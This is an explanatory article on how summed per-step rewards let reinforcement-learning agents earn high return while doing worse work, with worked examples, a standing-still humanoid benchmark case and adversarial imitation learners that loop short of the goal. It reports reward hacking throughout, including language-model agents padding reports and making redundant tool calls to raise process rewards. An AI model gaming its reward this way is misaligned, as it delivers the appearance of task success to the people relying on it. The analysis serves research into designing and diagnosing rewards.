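# Per-step rewards as a proxy for quality: why reinforcement-learning agents can score high return while producing worse outputs

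## How adding up step rewards pays for length

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) respond, and a scoring rule assigns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and chess and, since 2022, to train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, at scale (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*).

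Designers usually can't directly reward what they want, such as a sound proof, a finished task or a satisfied reader. Instead they use a proxy reward, which a computer can score quickly and which normally goes along with the result they want. The independent measure of quality that the proxy should track is called the downstream measure. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains proxy reward through behaviour that doesn't improve the downstream measure, or harms it. One common form occurs when designers reward the agent at every step. A long run then collects more rewards than a short one, so training can raise the score by lengthening the run while the result gets worse.

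### Writing a report, one step at a time

At each step, an agent writing a report decides whether to add a paragraph, check a figure, reword a sentence, or hand in what it has. In other settings, a step is a movement of a robot's joints, a line of reasoning, or a call to a software tool. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026), which trains agents to edit film trailers, calls it a turn. The whole sequence from blank page to handing in is a trajectory, which many papers call an episode or a rollout. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do. It sets the probability of each action, such as adding a paragraph or handing in, given the current draft. Training changes only the policy.

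Designers can reward the agent for its report in two ways. With an outcome reward, a grader marks the finished report and the agent receives one number. With step rewards, a grader marks every paragraph, check and rewording as it happens. A single mark at the end of forty steps doesn't show which steps earned it, so learning from it is slow. Yang and colleagues describe a general tradeoff in which frequent rewards speed up training but are harder to get right, and every extra reward gives the policy something new to exploit.

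Training maximises the return, which is the sum of all the rewards in a trajectory. Many designers give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor between 0 and 1, called gamma, once for every step of delay. The return then becomes r1 + gamma × r2 + gamma² × r3 and so on. It is easy to misjudge how quickly a given gamma shrinks later rewards. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, Knox recommends working out when a reward has lost nine tenths of its value. This happens after about 22 steps at gamma 0.9, about 229 at 0.99, and about 2,300 at 0.999. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set gamma to 1, which means no discounting.

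### Length times average

Without discounting, the return equals the number of steps multiplied by the average step reward. Most of the mismatch between return and output quality follows from this.

Suppose the grader scores each step between 0 and 1. One policy writes a concise report in 8 steps that average 0.9, for a return of 7.2. Another takes 40 steps, most of them rewording and rechecking, that average 0.3, for a return of 12. Training on the return will push the agent towards the 40-step report, even though the grader correctly gave the padding low scores. Those low scores still add to the return, while the agent earns zero for every step after it submits the report.

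An outcome reward does not encourage length in this way. Without discounting, a good report earns 1 whether it takes 8 steps or 40. With gamma below 1, shorter trajectories earn more. At 0.99, the same reward is worth 0.93 on step 8 and 0.68 on step 40. Yang and colleagues point out that discounting could therefore be a simple way to control the length of a language model's answers, and that hardly anyone has tried it. This control matters more for language models than for most agents because a language model ends its own answer by producing an end marker, so length is one of the things the policy learns. In classical tasks, the environment usually determines when a trajectory ends.

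A single reward for a whole trajectory can also favour length, because it can be broken down into step rewards. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, study a recommender system that leads a user through a path of items towards a target item. They observe that any score for a whole path is the sum of the changes in score as each item is added. If the average change is positive, longer paths score higher on average, whether or not the designer intended it. They found positive average changes for all three scores they tried, including one that already divides by length, the average probability that the user accepts an item on the path. Dividing by length removes the reward for adding a step of ordinary quality, but it does not help if scores tend to rise as the trajectory goes on.

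Averaging is still a sensible fix. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward scheme for agents that operate a computer, uses the mean of the step scores instead of their sum, so a longer run earns nothing for its extra steps. But an average alone would rank a single excellent paragraph marked 0.95 above the 8-step report. SeekJudge combines the average with a score for the whole trajectory.

### When going on beats finishing

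The example so far compared two complete reports, but at each step the agent only chooses whether to continue or submit its report.

Let every further step pay a reward r, and let handing in pay a bonus B once and end the trajectory. An agent that goes on for ever collects r + gamma × r + gamma² × r and so on, which adds up to r / (1 − gamma). An agent that hands in now collects B. Going on for ever therefore wins whenever

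r / (1 − gamma) > B, or equivalently r > (1 − gamma) × B.

Suppose each step earns a reward of r = 0.05 and finishing earns B = 1. At gamma = 0.99, continuing forever is worth 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, so the best policy never hands in the report. At gamma = 0.9, continuing forever is worth 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5, so the best policy hands it in immediately. The best policy changes at gamma = 0.95.

The best policy is either to finish now or never to finish. Going on for k steps and then handing in is worth (1 − gamma^k) × r / (1 − gamma) + gamma^k × B, which is a weighted average of the value of never finishing, r / (1 − gamma), and the value of finishing now, B. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of its two parts, so working a little longer and then finishing cannot beat both extremes. A small change in r or gamma can switch the best policy from one extreme to the other. Raising the bonus helps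 only if B comes to exceed r / (1 − gamma). At r = 0.05, that threshold is 5 for gamma 0.99 and 50 for gamma 0.999.

When gamma is 1, only a step limit keeps the sum of step rewards finite. The environment cuts off the trajectory at that limit, which researchers call truncation. Delay no longer reduces the value of B, and each extra step adds r, so any positive step reward favors delay. With a limit of 40 steps and the same r and B, handing in on step 8 earns 7 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.35, handing in on step 40 earns 39 × 0.05 + 1 = 2.95, and reaching the limit without delivering earns 40 × 0.05 = 2.00. The optimal policy therefore writes until the last permitted step and then delivers. A policy that misjudges the limit and delivers nothing still earns more than one that hands in as soon as it can, provided that more than B / r = 20 steps remained at that point.

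Paying only for useful steps does not settle the matter either. Knox gives the example of an agent on a grid that receives +1 for each move towards a goal square and 0 for any other move. Its return is the number of goal-approaching moves, so the best policy steps back, steps forward again, and never arrives. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, cites a threshold for a closely related case: looping pays more than finishing once gamma reaches 0.618. A short calculation produces the same figure. One move from the goal, the agent can finish and collect 1. Or it can step back for 0, forward for 1, back for 0 and so on, which is worth gamma / (1 − gamma²), and this passes 1 when gamma passes 0.618. Practical values of gamma are nearly always far above that. (Potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that charges for the step back what it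 paid for the step forward, closes this particular loop.)

A simple check for an undiscounted task is whether it contains a loop, a stretch that begins and ends in the same situation, with a positive total reward. If it does, an agent can earn more by repeating the loop enough times than by any way of finishing the task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyzed 90 small grid worlds and suggested that the sign of the best loop's total reward could predict which of two ways of using a learned reward would work better. The experiments matched this prediction.

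### Negative step rewards and the early exit

If positive step rewards make agents linger, a designer may penalize each step instead. This can be just as harmful because it reverses the incentive. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) notes that in a task that can end early, negative rewards along the way encourage ending it, and positive ones encourage prolonging it.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that changing the sign of a step reward can reverse the best policy. In its grid world, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route there. If the reward is +1 instead, or any other positive number, the best policy avoids the goal. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes a smaller example with only three states. The agent can move back and forth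 between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the trajectory. One version gives a reward of +1 on every step and the other gives −1. A learning method with a built-in bias towards ending early will do well on the −1 version and fail on the +1 version, and a method with the opposite bias will do the reverse. A good result on only one version is therefore not evidence that the method has learned anything.

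A per-step penalty works well when the agent can end the episode only by succeeding, but it can fail when there are other ways to end it. Suppose each step of writing a report gives a reward of −0.05, an acceptable report earns 1, and the agent can quit at any time for a reward of 0. If an acceptable report takes 10 steps, finishing earns about 0.5, which is better than quitting. If it takes 30 steps, finishing earns −0.5, so the agent does better by quitting at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever is worth −5, so even quitting with a penalty of 4 is better than never stopping.

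*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) includes experiments on grid tasks where agents could end a run early only by completing the task. Negative rewards worked better than positive ones there, because agents given positive rewards ran to the time limit. In another task, GoToDoor, negative rewards led to shorter runs than a mix of positive and negative rewards, but also to a lower success rate, because agents ended runs without completing the task.

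Summing step rewards can also affect output length in language models. One natural step reward is the log-probability that a reference model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can never raise the sum. A toy proof in *Beyond Imitation* (2025) concludes that a model trained to maximize this sum will stop immediately wherever the end marker is the most likely next token.

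### Why one baseline for every trajectory cures neither

Comparing a trajectory with some average before learning from it, as most training methods already do, does not stop summed step rewards from favoring longer trajectories.

Policy-gradient methods, which dominate the training of language models, make an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. To reduce noise in learning, they first subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as recentring the signal, from how good the outcome was to how good it was compared with expectation. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains why. In any situation, the probabilities of all available actions sum to 1, so when the policy is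 adjusted, the changes in those probabilities sum to 0. If every change is multiplied by the same baseline, the total is still 0. The baseline can differ from one situation to the next, as long as it does not depend on the action taken.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the batch's average return, shifts every return by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. If the tight 8-step report and the padded 40-step report are in one batch, their returns are 7.2 and 12, and the average is 9.6. After subtraction, the tight report scores −2.4 and the padded one +2.4, so training makes padding more likely. If each step instead has a reward of −0.05, an agent that gives up after 2 steps has a return of −0.1, and one that completes an acceptable report in 30 steps has −1.5. The average is −0.8, so after subtraction the agent that gave up scores +0.7 and the one that completed the report scores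 −0.7.

Subtracting a constant from every step reward is a different operation. It lowers a return by the constant times the length, so long trajectories lose more. In the example, subtracting any constant above 0.15 gives the tight report the higher return. The table compares the ways of counting. Its two discounted rows assume that all steps within a report earn the same reward.

| How the rewards count | 8 steps averaging 0.9 | 40 steps averaging 0.3 |
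|---|---|---|
| Sum, no discount | 7.2 | 12 |
| Sum, gamma 0.99 | 6.95 | 9.93 |
| Sum, gamma 0.9 | 5.13 | 2.96 |
| Sum, minus one baseline of 9.6 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| Sum, after taking 0.4 off every step | +4 | −4 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The 0.4 is the mean reward over all 48 steps, and subtracting it is essentially what Hou and colleagues do. They estimate the mean step reward during the first round of training, freeze it, and subtract it from every later step, so that extending a path brings no gain on average. If the policy improves and its ordinary steps score above the frozen mean, longer paths raise the return again. On a hard task where even good steps score below the mean, the agent gets the highest return by stopping early. *Beyond Imitation* calls its own remedy a baseline, and it works because it is also subtracted at every token.

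Knox and colleagues point out that if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward shifts all returns equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. They suspect this is part of why researchers so often force tasks to run for a fixed number of steps.

### Three causes of high return and poor work

When the return goes up and the work gets worse, three different things may have happened, and they call for different repairs.

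Adding up step rewards may itself favour length. The padded report scores 12 against 7.2 for the better report, even though each step is marked fairly. Better training makes the problem worse because the agent finds the padded report sooner. Designers can detect the fault without training anything by writing down two trajectories that everybody would rank the same way and computing both returns. Knox does this for self-driving cars. Suppose a car gets +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes scores +3, while a car that stays parked scores 0, though any passenger would prefer to stay parked. Of nine published reward functions for driving that allowed the comparison, seven ranked the crash higher.

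The step scores themselves may also be wrong. In reasoning and tool use, they often come from a process reward model, which rates each intermediate step. If it gives padding 0.8 where a careful reader would give 0.3, neither averaging the scores nor subtracting a constant corrects the error. These errors also accumulate as trajectories grow longer, though theory can bound how much. The trailer-editing agents of Zhao and colleagues seem to be an example. Each turn's score counted only relative to the scores of other attempts at the same turn, which should remove most of the reward for length. Yet with a constant weight on these scores, the agents drifted into excessive reasoning and redundant tool calls. Process rewards kept rising while the task completion rate and the scores of the finished edits fell. The most likely cause is that the judge kept giving high scores to turns that no longer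 helped the edit. The relative scoring may still leave some reward for length, though, because late turns are compared only with those of other long attempts.

Alternatively, training may get stuck on a poor policy even though a better one would earn a higher return. Hou and colleagues make this argument about their recommender. They trained a separate policy on each of their three scores, on film and book data, with paths of at most 10 items. Within a few hundred updates, the paths had grown to the maximum length and become nearly identical for every user. Hou and colleagues grant that the best possible path may well be long, but they argue that the problem arises during training. Early on, the sampled paths differ far more in length than in quality, so the quickest way to increase reward is to keep adding items. By the time the policy has learned to do this, its choices are no longer varied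 enough to find good items.

Hou and colleagues prove a simplified version. Let the policy stop at each step with probability p, and let each further step have a positive expected reward. Training then drives p toward zero in proportion to 1/s, where s is training time. This happens because, near zero, both the gradient on the parameter that sets p and that parameter's effect on p shrink in proportion to p. The probability therefore falls at a speed proportional to p², which gives a curve of the form 1/s. The policy can still stop, but it samples short paths more and more rarely and so has fewer chances to learn from them. When Hou and colleagues removed the reward for length, the final policy scored better and its paths had more reasonable lengths. This result fits the explanation that the earlier policies were stuck better than the explanation that long, poor paths were the true optimum.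 The scores come from a simulated user, so the finding concerns the optimiser and is only weak evidence about real audiences.

A researcher can tell the three causes apart by computing the return of a trajectory that an independent judge considers good. If that return is higher than the agent's current return, the optimiser is at fault, and more exploration or a cleaner learning signal may help. If it is lower, the researcher can compare the step scores with the judge's view of each step. Disagreement means the scorer is at fault, while agreement means the problem is how the scores add up. The causes can also occur together. Positive step rewards of the kind Hou and colleagues measured can trap an optimiser in one task and make padding the true optimum in another.

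### Tasks where lasting longer is the goal

Step rewards can still be a good choice. In a standard exercise, an agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on top of it. It receives +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, and the trajectory ends when the pole falls. The average step reward is always 1, so the return equals the trajectory's length, which is what the designer wants to maximize. The obvious outcome reward, −1 for dropping the pole, works worse without discounting. The penalty is the same after ten steps as after ten thousand, so the agent has no reason to delay the fall unless it can prevent it forever. A reward of −1 per step also works in the grid world, where the designer wants short trajectories. The return is minus the number of steps taken to reach the goal, and reaching the goal is the only way to end the trajectory.

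Wang similarly distinguishes survival-based tasks, where the agent should stay in good states for as long as possible, from goal-based tasks, where it should get somewhere and stop. In Wang's experiments, agents learned from expert recordings on six simulated control tasks. With a reward that was always positive, they scored above 0.9 on a normalised scale on every task. With one that was always negative, they reached or came close to that level on two tasks and scored about zero on the other four. The two tasks where they did well involve a running cheetah and a reaching arm, which cannot end the run by falling. Every trajectory therefore has the same length and the sign of the reward doesn't matter, as the condition given by Knox and colleagues predicts. The other four involve walking or hopping bodies, and the run ends if they fall, so a penalty on every step gives the agent an incentive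 to fall.

Many tasks require both survival and progress. A simulated humanoid cannot walk once it has fallen, so designers commonly add a survival bonus to the reward for moving forward. This bonus is a fixed positive reward for every step on which the trajectory has not ended. Its size relative to the reward for speed determines whether the agent earns the highest return by walking or by merely staying upright.

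## A simulated humanoid that scores by standing still

A widely used set of walking tasks includes a survival bonus so large that an agent can score well without walking. The tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. OpenAI Gym, a library of training environments, offers six of them: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker, an ant and a humanoid. At each step the agent reads the state of the body, such as the angles and speeds of its joints, and sets the force at each joint. A trajectory lasts at most 1,000 steps.

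The reward for each step is mainly the body's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. For the hopper, walker, ant and humanoid, the designers added a survival bonus and made a fall end the trajectory. The humanoid's bonus is 5 per step, so a humanoid that stands still for all 1,000 steps collects 5,000, minus a little for the effort of staying upright. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, pointed this out and added that a humanoid can pass 5,000 by falling forward at the end.

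### How a random search learned to stand

Mania and colleagues wanted the simplest method that could solve these tasks, so they did not use a neural network. Their policy is a grid of numbers, called weights, that converts the state of the body into an action using only multiplication and addition. Training starts with every weight at zero. In each cycle, the program draws a set of random changes to the weights and runs two trajectories for each change, one with it added to the current weights and one with it subtracted. It then shifts the weights along each change in proportion to the difference between the two returns. The method learns only from each trajectory's total return and ignores which steps earned it.

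Mania and colleagues made this old idea competitive with three refinements. They divided each shift by the spread of the returns, rescaled the state readings so that all had a similar influence, and in some versions discarded the least promising changes. They could not train the humanoid without rescaling the readings.

With the survival bonus in place, the search produced policies that kept the bodies standing still for a thousand steps. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Early in training, one change to the weights makes the humanoid lunge forward, which earns 2 per step for speed on top of the bonus of 5. It falls after 60 steps with a total of 420. Another change stiffens the legs, and the humanoid stands in place for 150 steps and collects 750, so the search moves towards stiffness. Once the humanoid can stand for the whole trajectory, it earns 5,000, while a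 first stride that ends in a fall at step 100 earns 700. An agent learning to walk falls often, and each fall loses it the bonus for the remaining steps.

Mania and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the survival bonus during training and restoring it for evaluation. In training, standing still then scores slightly below zero, so even slow forward movement beats it. A fall loses only the progress the humanoid would have made afterwards. The best policies trained this way averaged 11,600 on the original reward, higher than any other result they had found in the literature. About 5,000 of that is survival bonus, and the other 6,600 is the reward for forward speed minus the penalty for effort.

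### Why the reward and the optimiser share the blame

Under the original reward, a walking humanoid scores 11,600 and a standing one about 5,000. Mania and colleagues call the standing policies "likely local optima", meaning policies that small changes make worse even though a very different policy would do much better. The gap between the two scores supports this description.

Of the three causes of high return and poor work, this result points to the optimiser, which stopped too soon. But the reward contributed too, because the same optimiser found walking once the bonus was removed. The inequality between prolonging and finishing explains only why the humanoid avoids falling. Walking for 1,000 steps earns the same bonus as standing for 1,000 steps, so the bonus changes only how much reward the humanoid loses when it falls while learning to walk.

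The same problem occurs with more complex policies. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes*, trained neural networks with evolution strategies, a related method that also learns by making random changes to the weights. On a later version of the humanoid task, they also found that the bonus encouraged policies that stood still until time ran out, and subtracted 5 from the reward at each step during training.

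Mania and colleagues suspect that the designers included the bonus to help policies that choose their actions partly at random. This randomness makes the body less likely to settle into standing still. The policies that Mania and colleagues used always gave the same action in the same state, and could stand perfectly still.

### Why removing the bonus can also fail

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker in a different physics simulator, Bullet, with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step. They averaged ten runs for each value and tested every policy without the bonus, so a walker could not raise its test score just by staying up.

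The middle value, the simulator's default, did clearly best. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward. With no bonus, it failed to learn a basic gait and settled on falling forward. Falling forward is the opposite kind of local optimum, because a lunge earns some forward speed at once and a walker that has not yet learned to balance gains little from staying up.

A rough calculation shows that a larger bonus makes standing still harder to beat. Suppose standing earns only the bonus, b, per step, and walking earns v more. A walker that falls after n steps collects n × (b + v), while a stander collects 1,000 × b. The walker therefore has to stay up for more than 1,000 × b / (b + v) steps to score higher. With v = 1, that is 500 steps at a bonus of 1 and 833 steps at a bonus of 5. With no bonus, even a single lunge forward scores higher than standing still.

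Mania and colleagues, by contrast, trained good walkers with no bonus at all, but they used a different optimiser, which compared whole trajectories produced by slightly different policies. Reda and colleagues used TD3, which estimates the future return of each action and explores by adding random noise to the actions. This noise disturbs balance, which may be why a moderate bonus helped. Their experiment shows that the bonus can help learning, but not what value would work elsewhere. They tested three values with one algorithm on one fairly simple body, and they warn that other algorithms may respond differently.

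In most of these benchmarks, the policy sets the forces on the joints. In robotics it more often sets a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller, acting like a spring and damper, pulls the joint towards it. Reda and colleagues found that using target angles makes an agent more likely to get stuck standing still, because the policy can hold a standing pose by giving the same targets at every step. They solved this without changing the reward by first training the agent from a wider range of starting poses, then returning to the usual start once it had learned a basic gait.

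### What a benchmark score can hide

Researchers often compare methods by how many trajectories each needs to reach a set score. Earlier papers used thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280 for the humanoid. It can reach the first by standing still for 500 steps, and the second by standing for the whole trajectory and earning an average of 0.28 per step from movement. Mania and colleagues considered neither a meaningful test of walking and used 6,000 instead, a figure from an earlier paper on evolution strategies. Even at 6,000, five sixths of the score can come from the bonus for staying upright.

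Very different behaviours can also earn the same return. A humanoid that moves as well as the best policy earns about 11.6 per step. If it falls after 431 steps, its return is 5,000, the same as a humanoid that never moves. A learning curve that climbs from zero to 5,000 and levels off may therefore suggest that an agent has half learned to walk, when it has learned only to stand. A reader who knows the average trajectory length can correct for this by subtracting 5 for every step, which leaves the moving humanoid with about 2,800 and the motionless one with just below zero.

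Even without the bonus, return is an incomplete measure of how well a humanoid walks. Mania and colleagues repeated their training with 100 different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a run. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. The reward covers speed and effort, so these gaits score the same as ordinary walking if they are equally fast and take equal effort. A high score may also depend on starting from a familiar pose. Reda and colleagues trained several walkers from nearly identical poses. One averaged 2,459 from those poses, but about 10 when its joints started anywhere in their full range. A walker trained on the full range reached 585.

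### What newer benchmarks and robots do about the bonus

One newer approach is to multiply the rewards for balance and speed, so that an agent needs both to score well. The walking task in *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 27 tasks for a simulated humanoid, multiplies a score for standing upright with little effort by a score for speed, which reaches its maximum at 1 metre per second. A robot that stands still or dives forward therefore gets a low reward.

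Some tasks in the benchmark don't follow this rule. In a task where the robot walks between poles, Sferrazza and colleagues add the two scores with equal weight, so a robot that stands still can earn about half the maximum. In a task where the robot reaches for a point, it receives 5 per step for keeping its pelvis upright, another 5 when its hand is within a metre of the target, and another 10 when the hand is within 5 centimetres. Standing with a hand near the target therefore earns half the full reward. Because of this, Sferrazza and colleagues mark a success level on each task's learning curve so that readers can compare the return with it.

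Multiplying the reward terms does not remove the robot's caution either. On a hurdle course with a multiplied reward, the robot learned to run at the expected speed but not to jump. It found poses that let it hit the hurdle and stay stable, so the trajectory continued. On a high bar, it learned to hold on and avoid ending the trajectory, but struggled to learn the swing. In work on real robots, *Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version, in which policies trained on reward alone often rely mainly on their legs, even where an obstacle calls for hands and knees. The researchers taught climbing and vaulting from recorded motions instead.

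Most researchers who train real robots still use a survival bonus. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) cut their reward to fewer than ten terms but kept a per-step reward for staying alive. One likely reason is that many of the other terms are penalties, so without the bonus a robot could score higher by falling early. They also phase in the penalties as the robot learns to stay up longer.

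Unlike the old benchmark, their recipe gives the robot a commanded speed and direction and rewards it mainly for matching them. The command is to stand in about a fifth of cases, so standing still is sometimes correct but usually a poor match. Their learning curves show only the reward for matching the commanded forward and sideways speed, not the survival reward. Another walking method for the same kind of robot, *RuN* (2025), gives 1 for each step alive and −200 for a fall, so one fall cancels the survival reward of 200 steps. A penalty that large also heavily punishes failed attempts to walk, so such a design depends on other reward terms to get the robot to move forward.

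Bohlinger and Peters (2026) use no fixed bonus in *STRIDE*. They reward a humanoid for following a target acceleration, with the reward shifted so that a robot standing still gets exactly zero from this term. A second term rewards holding the commanded speed. By their formula, a motionless robot earns about 2% of that term's maximum once the target speed has risen to the commanded one. The penalty for a fall equals the reward for 20 steps of holding the speed perfectly.

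They also judge success without using the return. A run counts as having learned to walk when, in three consecutive stretches of training, the robot stays up for at least 500 of 600 steps on average and moves at 0.4 metres per second or more, against a command of 0.5. The speed requirement rules out robots that stay up by standing still. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) likewise judges walking policies for three humanoid robots by how accurately and quickly they follow commands, how well they recover from pushes, and how closely their movements match recordings of people.

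The robots in *STRIDE* all learned to walk within 14 minutes of simulated experience, and the final policies moved at 0.48 metres per second. They fell about 440 times while learning. Across all the successful runs, including those with slower variants of the method, 99% of the falls came before the robot could walk. This fits Mania and colleagues' explanation for the standing humanoid, that an agent has to try policies that fall to find one that walks. On a physical robot, every fall wears down the hardware and requires a reset, so designers have a practical reason to discourage falls even though learning seems to require them.

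## Imitation learners that avoid finishing

Choosing the size of a survival bonus by hand is hard, so some researchers use a program to learn the reward from recordings of an expert doing the task. The agent still receives this learned reward at every step, and training still adds it up. With one common version, agents learn to follow the expert almost to the goal and then stop short, because reaching the goal ends the trajectory and the rewards.

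The method, adversarial imitation learning, trains two neural networks against each other, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator takes a single step, meaning a situation and an action, and estimates the probability D that it came from the expert and not the agent. In each training cycle, the agent runs trajectories, the discriminator trains on a mix of the agent's and the expert's steps, and a formula turns D into the step reward. The policy then trains to raise its return. As the agent improves, its steps become harder to tell from the expert's. Against a perfect imitator, the discriminator could do no better than D = 0.5 on every step. Ho and Ermon introduced the scheme in 2016 as generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL.

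### Two formulas with opposite signs

Researchers have mostly used −log(1 − D) or log(D) as the reward. Both increase with D, so steps that look more like the expert's get a higher reward. But D lies between 0 and 1, so log(D) is negative on every step, however good, and −log(1 − D) is positive on every step, however bad. The last column of the table shows the sum of the two formulas, which can be positive or negative depending on D.

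| D | −log(1 − D) | log(D) | log(D) − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

The sign of the reward matters because imitation algorithms implicitly assign zero reward to all the time after a trajectory ends, as Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so any step is better than being finished, which produces survival bias. With log(D), which is always negative, any step is worse than being finished, which produces termination bias.

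An imitation reward can produce a respectable score just by being positive. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the simulated one-legged hopper with an untrained discriminator that output D = 0.5 at every step. The agent received a reward of 0.69 per step whatever it did, so it learned nothing about the expert. It still reached a return of around 1,000 on the task's own reward, about a third of the expert's, and beat an agent trained to predict the expert's actions directly. The task's reward includes a survival bonus of 1 per step, so a hopper that merely stood for 1,000 steps would score about the same.

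Implementations of the same algorithm can have opposite biases. *DERAIL* ran three public implementations of GAIL on its pair of three-state tasks. Two matched the expert on the task where the reward is +1 per step and did worse than random on the task where it is −1. The third did the reverse.

### Looping one step short of the goal

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara worked out when survival bias beats imitation, in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They assume an ideal discriminator that pays R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. The expert reaches the goal in p steps, so an agent that copies it exactly collects

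R + gamma × R + … + gamma^(p−1) × R = R × (1 − gamma^p) / (1 − gamma).

Another agent copies the expert for p − 1 steps. One move from the goal, it takes a wrong action for 0, then the expert's action for R, then a wrong one again, and so on for ever. It collects

R × (1 − gamma^(p−1)) / (1 − gamma) + R × gamma^p / (1 − gamma²).

Both agents earn the same over the first p − 1 steps, so we only need to compare what they earn afterwards. Dividing both remainders by gamma^(p−1) × R gives the same choice the grid agent faced earlier, between 1 for finishing and gamma / (1 − gamma²) for looping. Looping therefore earns at least as much when gamma ≥ 1 − gamma², or about 0.618 and above. This threshold doesn't depend on the path length or the size of the reward, so neither an easier task nor a larger reward removes the problem.

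With p = 10, R = 1 and gamma = 0.99, the agent that finishes collects a discounted return of 9.56 and the one that loops collects 54.1. At gamma = 0.6, the loop is worth 0.94 times as much as the finishing step, so finishing is slightly better. A time limit does not change the threshold, which is gamma = 0.618. An agent that makes a single detour and then finishes gets gamma × R + gamma² × R instead of R, which is also better above that threshold.

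An agent can earn more reward than the expert by looping, even when the discriminator keeps learning and scores the loop lower, as a small example from Kostrikov and colleagues shows. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A discriminator fully trained against this agent gives D = 0.5 to the move from 1 to 2, two thirds to the move into the goal, and about 0 to the move back, which the expert never makes. At gamma 0.99, the agent's route earns 2.44 and the expert's earns 1.78. The expert's route would earn more only if the reward for moving from 1 to 2 were below about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, but it is 63%.

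Jena and colleagues checked the prediction on five small grid worlds, using 1,000 expert trajectories of roughly 10 steps each. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested it on 20 trajectories per seed. With the reward −log(1 − D), agents solved 3% of trials in the simplest world, an empty room with a goal square, and none in the other four.

### The wrong door and the lava

An agent trained on log(D) tries to end the episode as quickly as possible, which works well if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. Agents trained on log(D) succeeded in every test in the empty room and in a world where the agent must find a key and unlock a door. In the empty room, they succeeded even with D fixed at 0.5, which gave them no information about the expert.

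In the other three worlds, a trajectory can also end in failure. GoToDoor has four doors of different colours, and opening any of them ends the trajectory, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ends the trajectory whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift the agent must cross a room with lava by the walls, and the trajectory ends when it touches the lava or reaches the goal.

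An agent's improvement can make the wrong door the better choice, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the red door is 10 steps away and a wrong door is 2 steps away. Early in training, few of the agent's steps resemble the expert's, so the discriminator might give D = 0.9 on the way to the red door. The total penalty for those ten steps is then 10 × 0.11 = 1.1. Two steps to the wrong door at D = 0.1 give a penalty of 4.6, so the red door is the better choice. Once the agent copies the expert well, D on the way to the red door falls towards 0.5 and the penalty rises towards 6.9, which makes the wrong door the better choice.

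With D fixed at 0.5, the agents in GoToDoor headed for the nearest door. Jena and colleagues describe the success rate as 25%, as expected with four doors, but it was 38% in their final tests.

### A learned reward for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the cause by replacing the default zero reward after a trajectory ends with a learned one. They treat a finished trajectory as continuing forever in a special end state. A marker in the input identifies this state, and the discriminator scores it like any other. The reward for the final step then includes the discounted sum of all later end-state rewards, gamma × r_end / (1 − gamma), where r_end is the learned reward for one step in the end state.

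Suppose the expert finishes in 10 steps and the agent takes 100. The end state appears once in each trajectory, so it makes up 1 in 11 of the expert's records and 1 in 101 of the agent's. The best possible discriminator gives it D = 0.90. Under the formula log(D) − log(1 − D), the end state then gives a reward of about 2.2 per step, so finishing adds a discounted return of about 220 at gamma 0.99. In a walking task, the expert never falls, so the end state appears only in the agent's records, D is close to 0, and falling brings a large negative return. The designer does not have to specify whether ending is good or bad, because the discriminator learns this from the records.

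The repair worked on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The agent learned from demonstrations by people who had steered the arm in virtual reality. Given 600 demonstrations, an agent trained on −log(1 − D) without the end state failed completely. With a learned end-state reward, the agent soon imitated the demonstrators.

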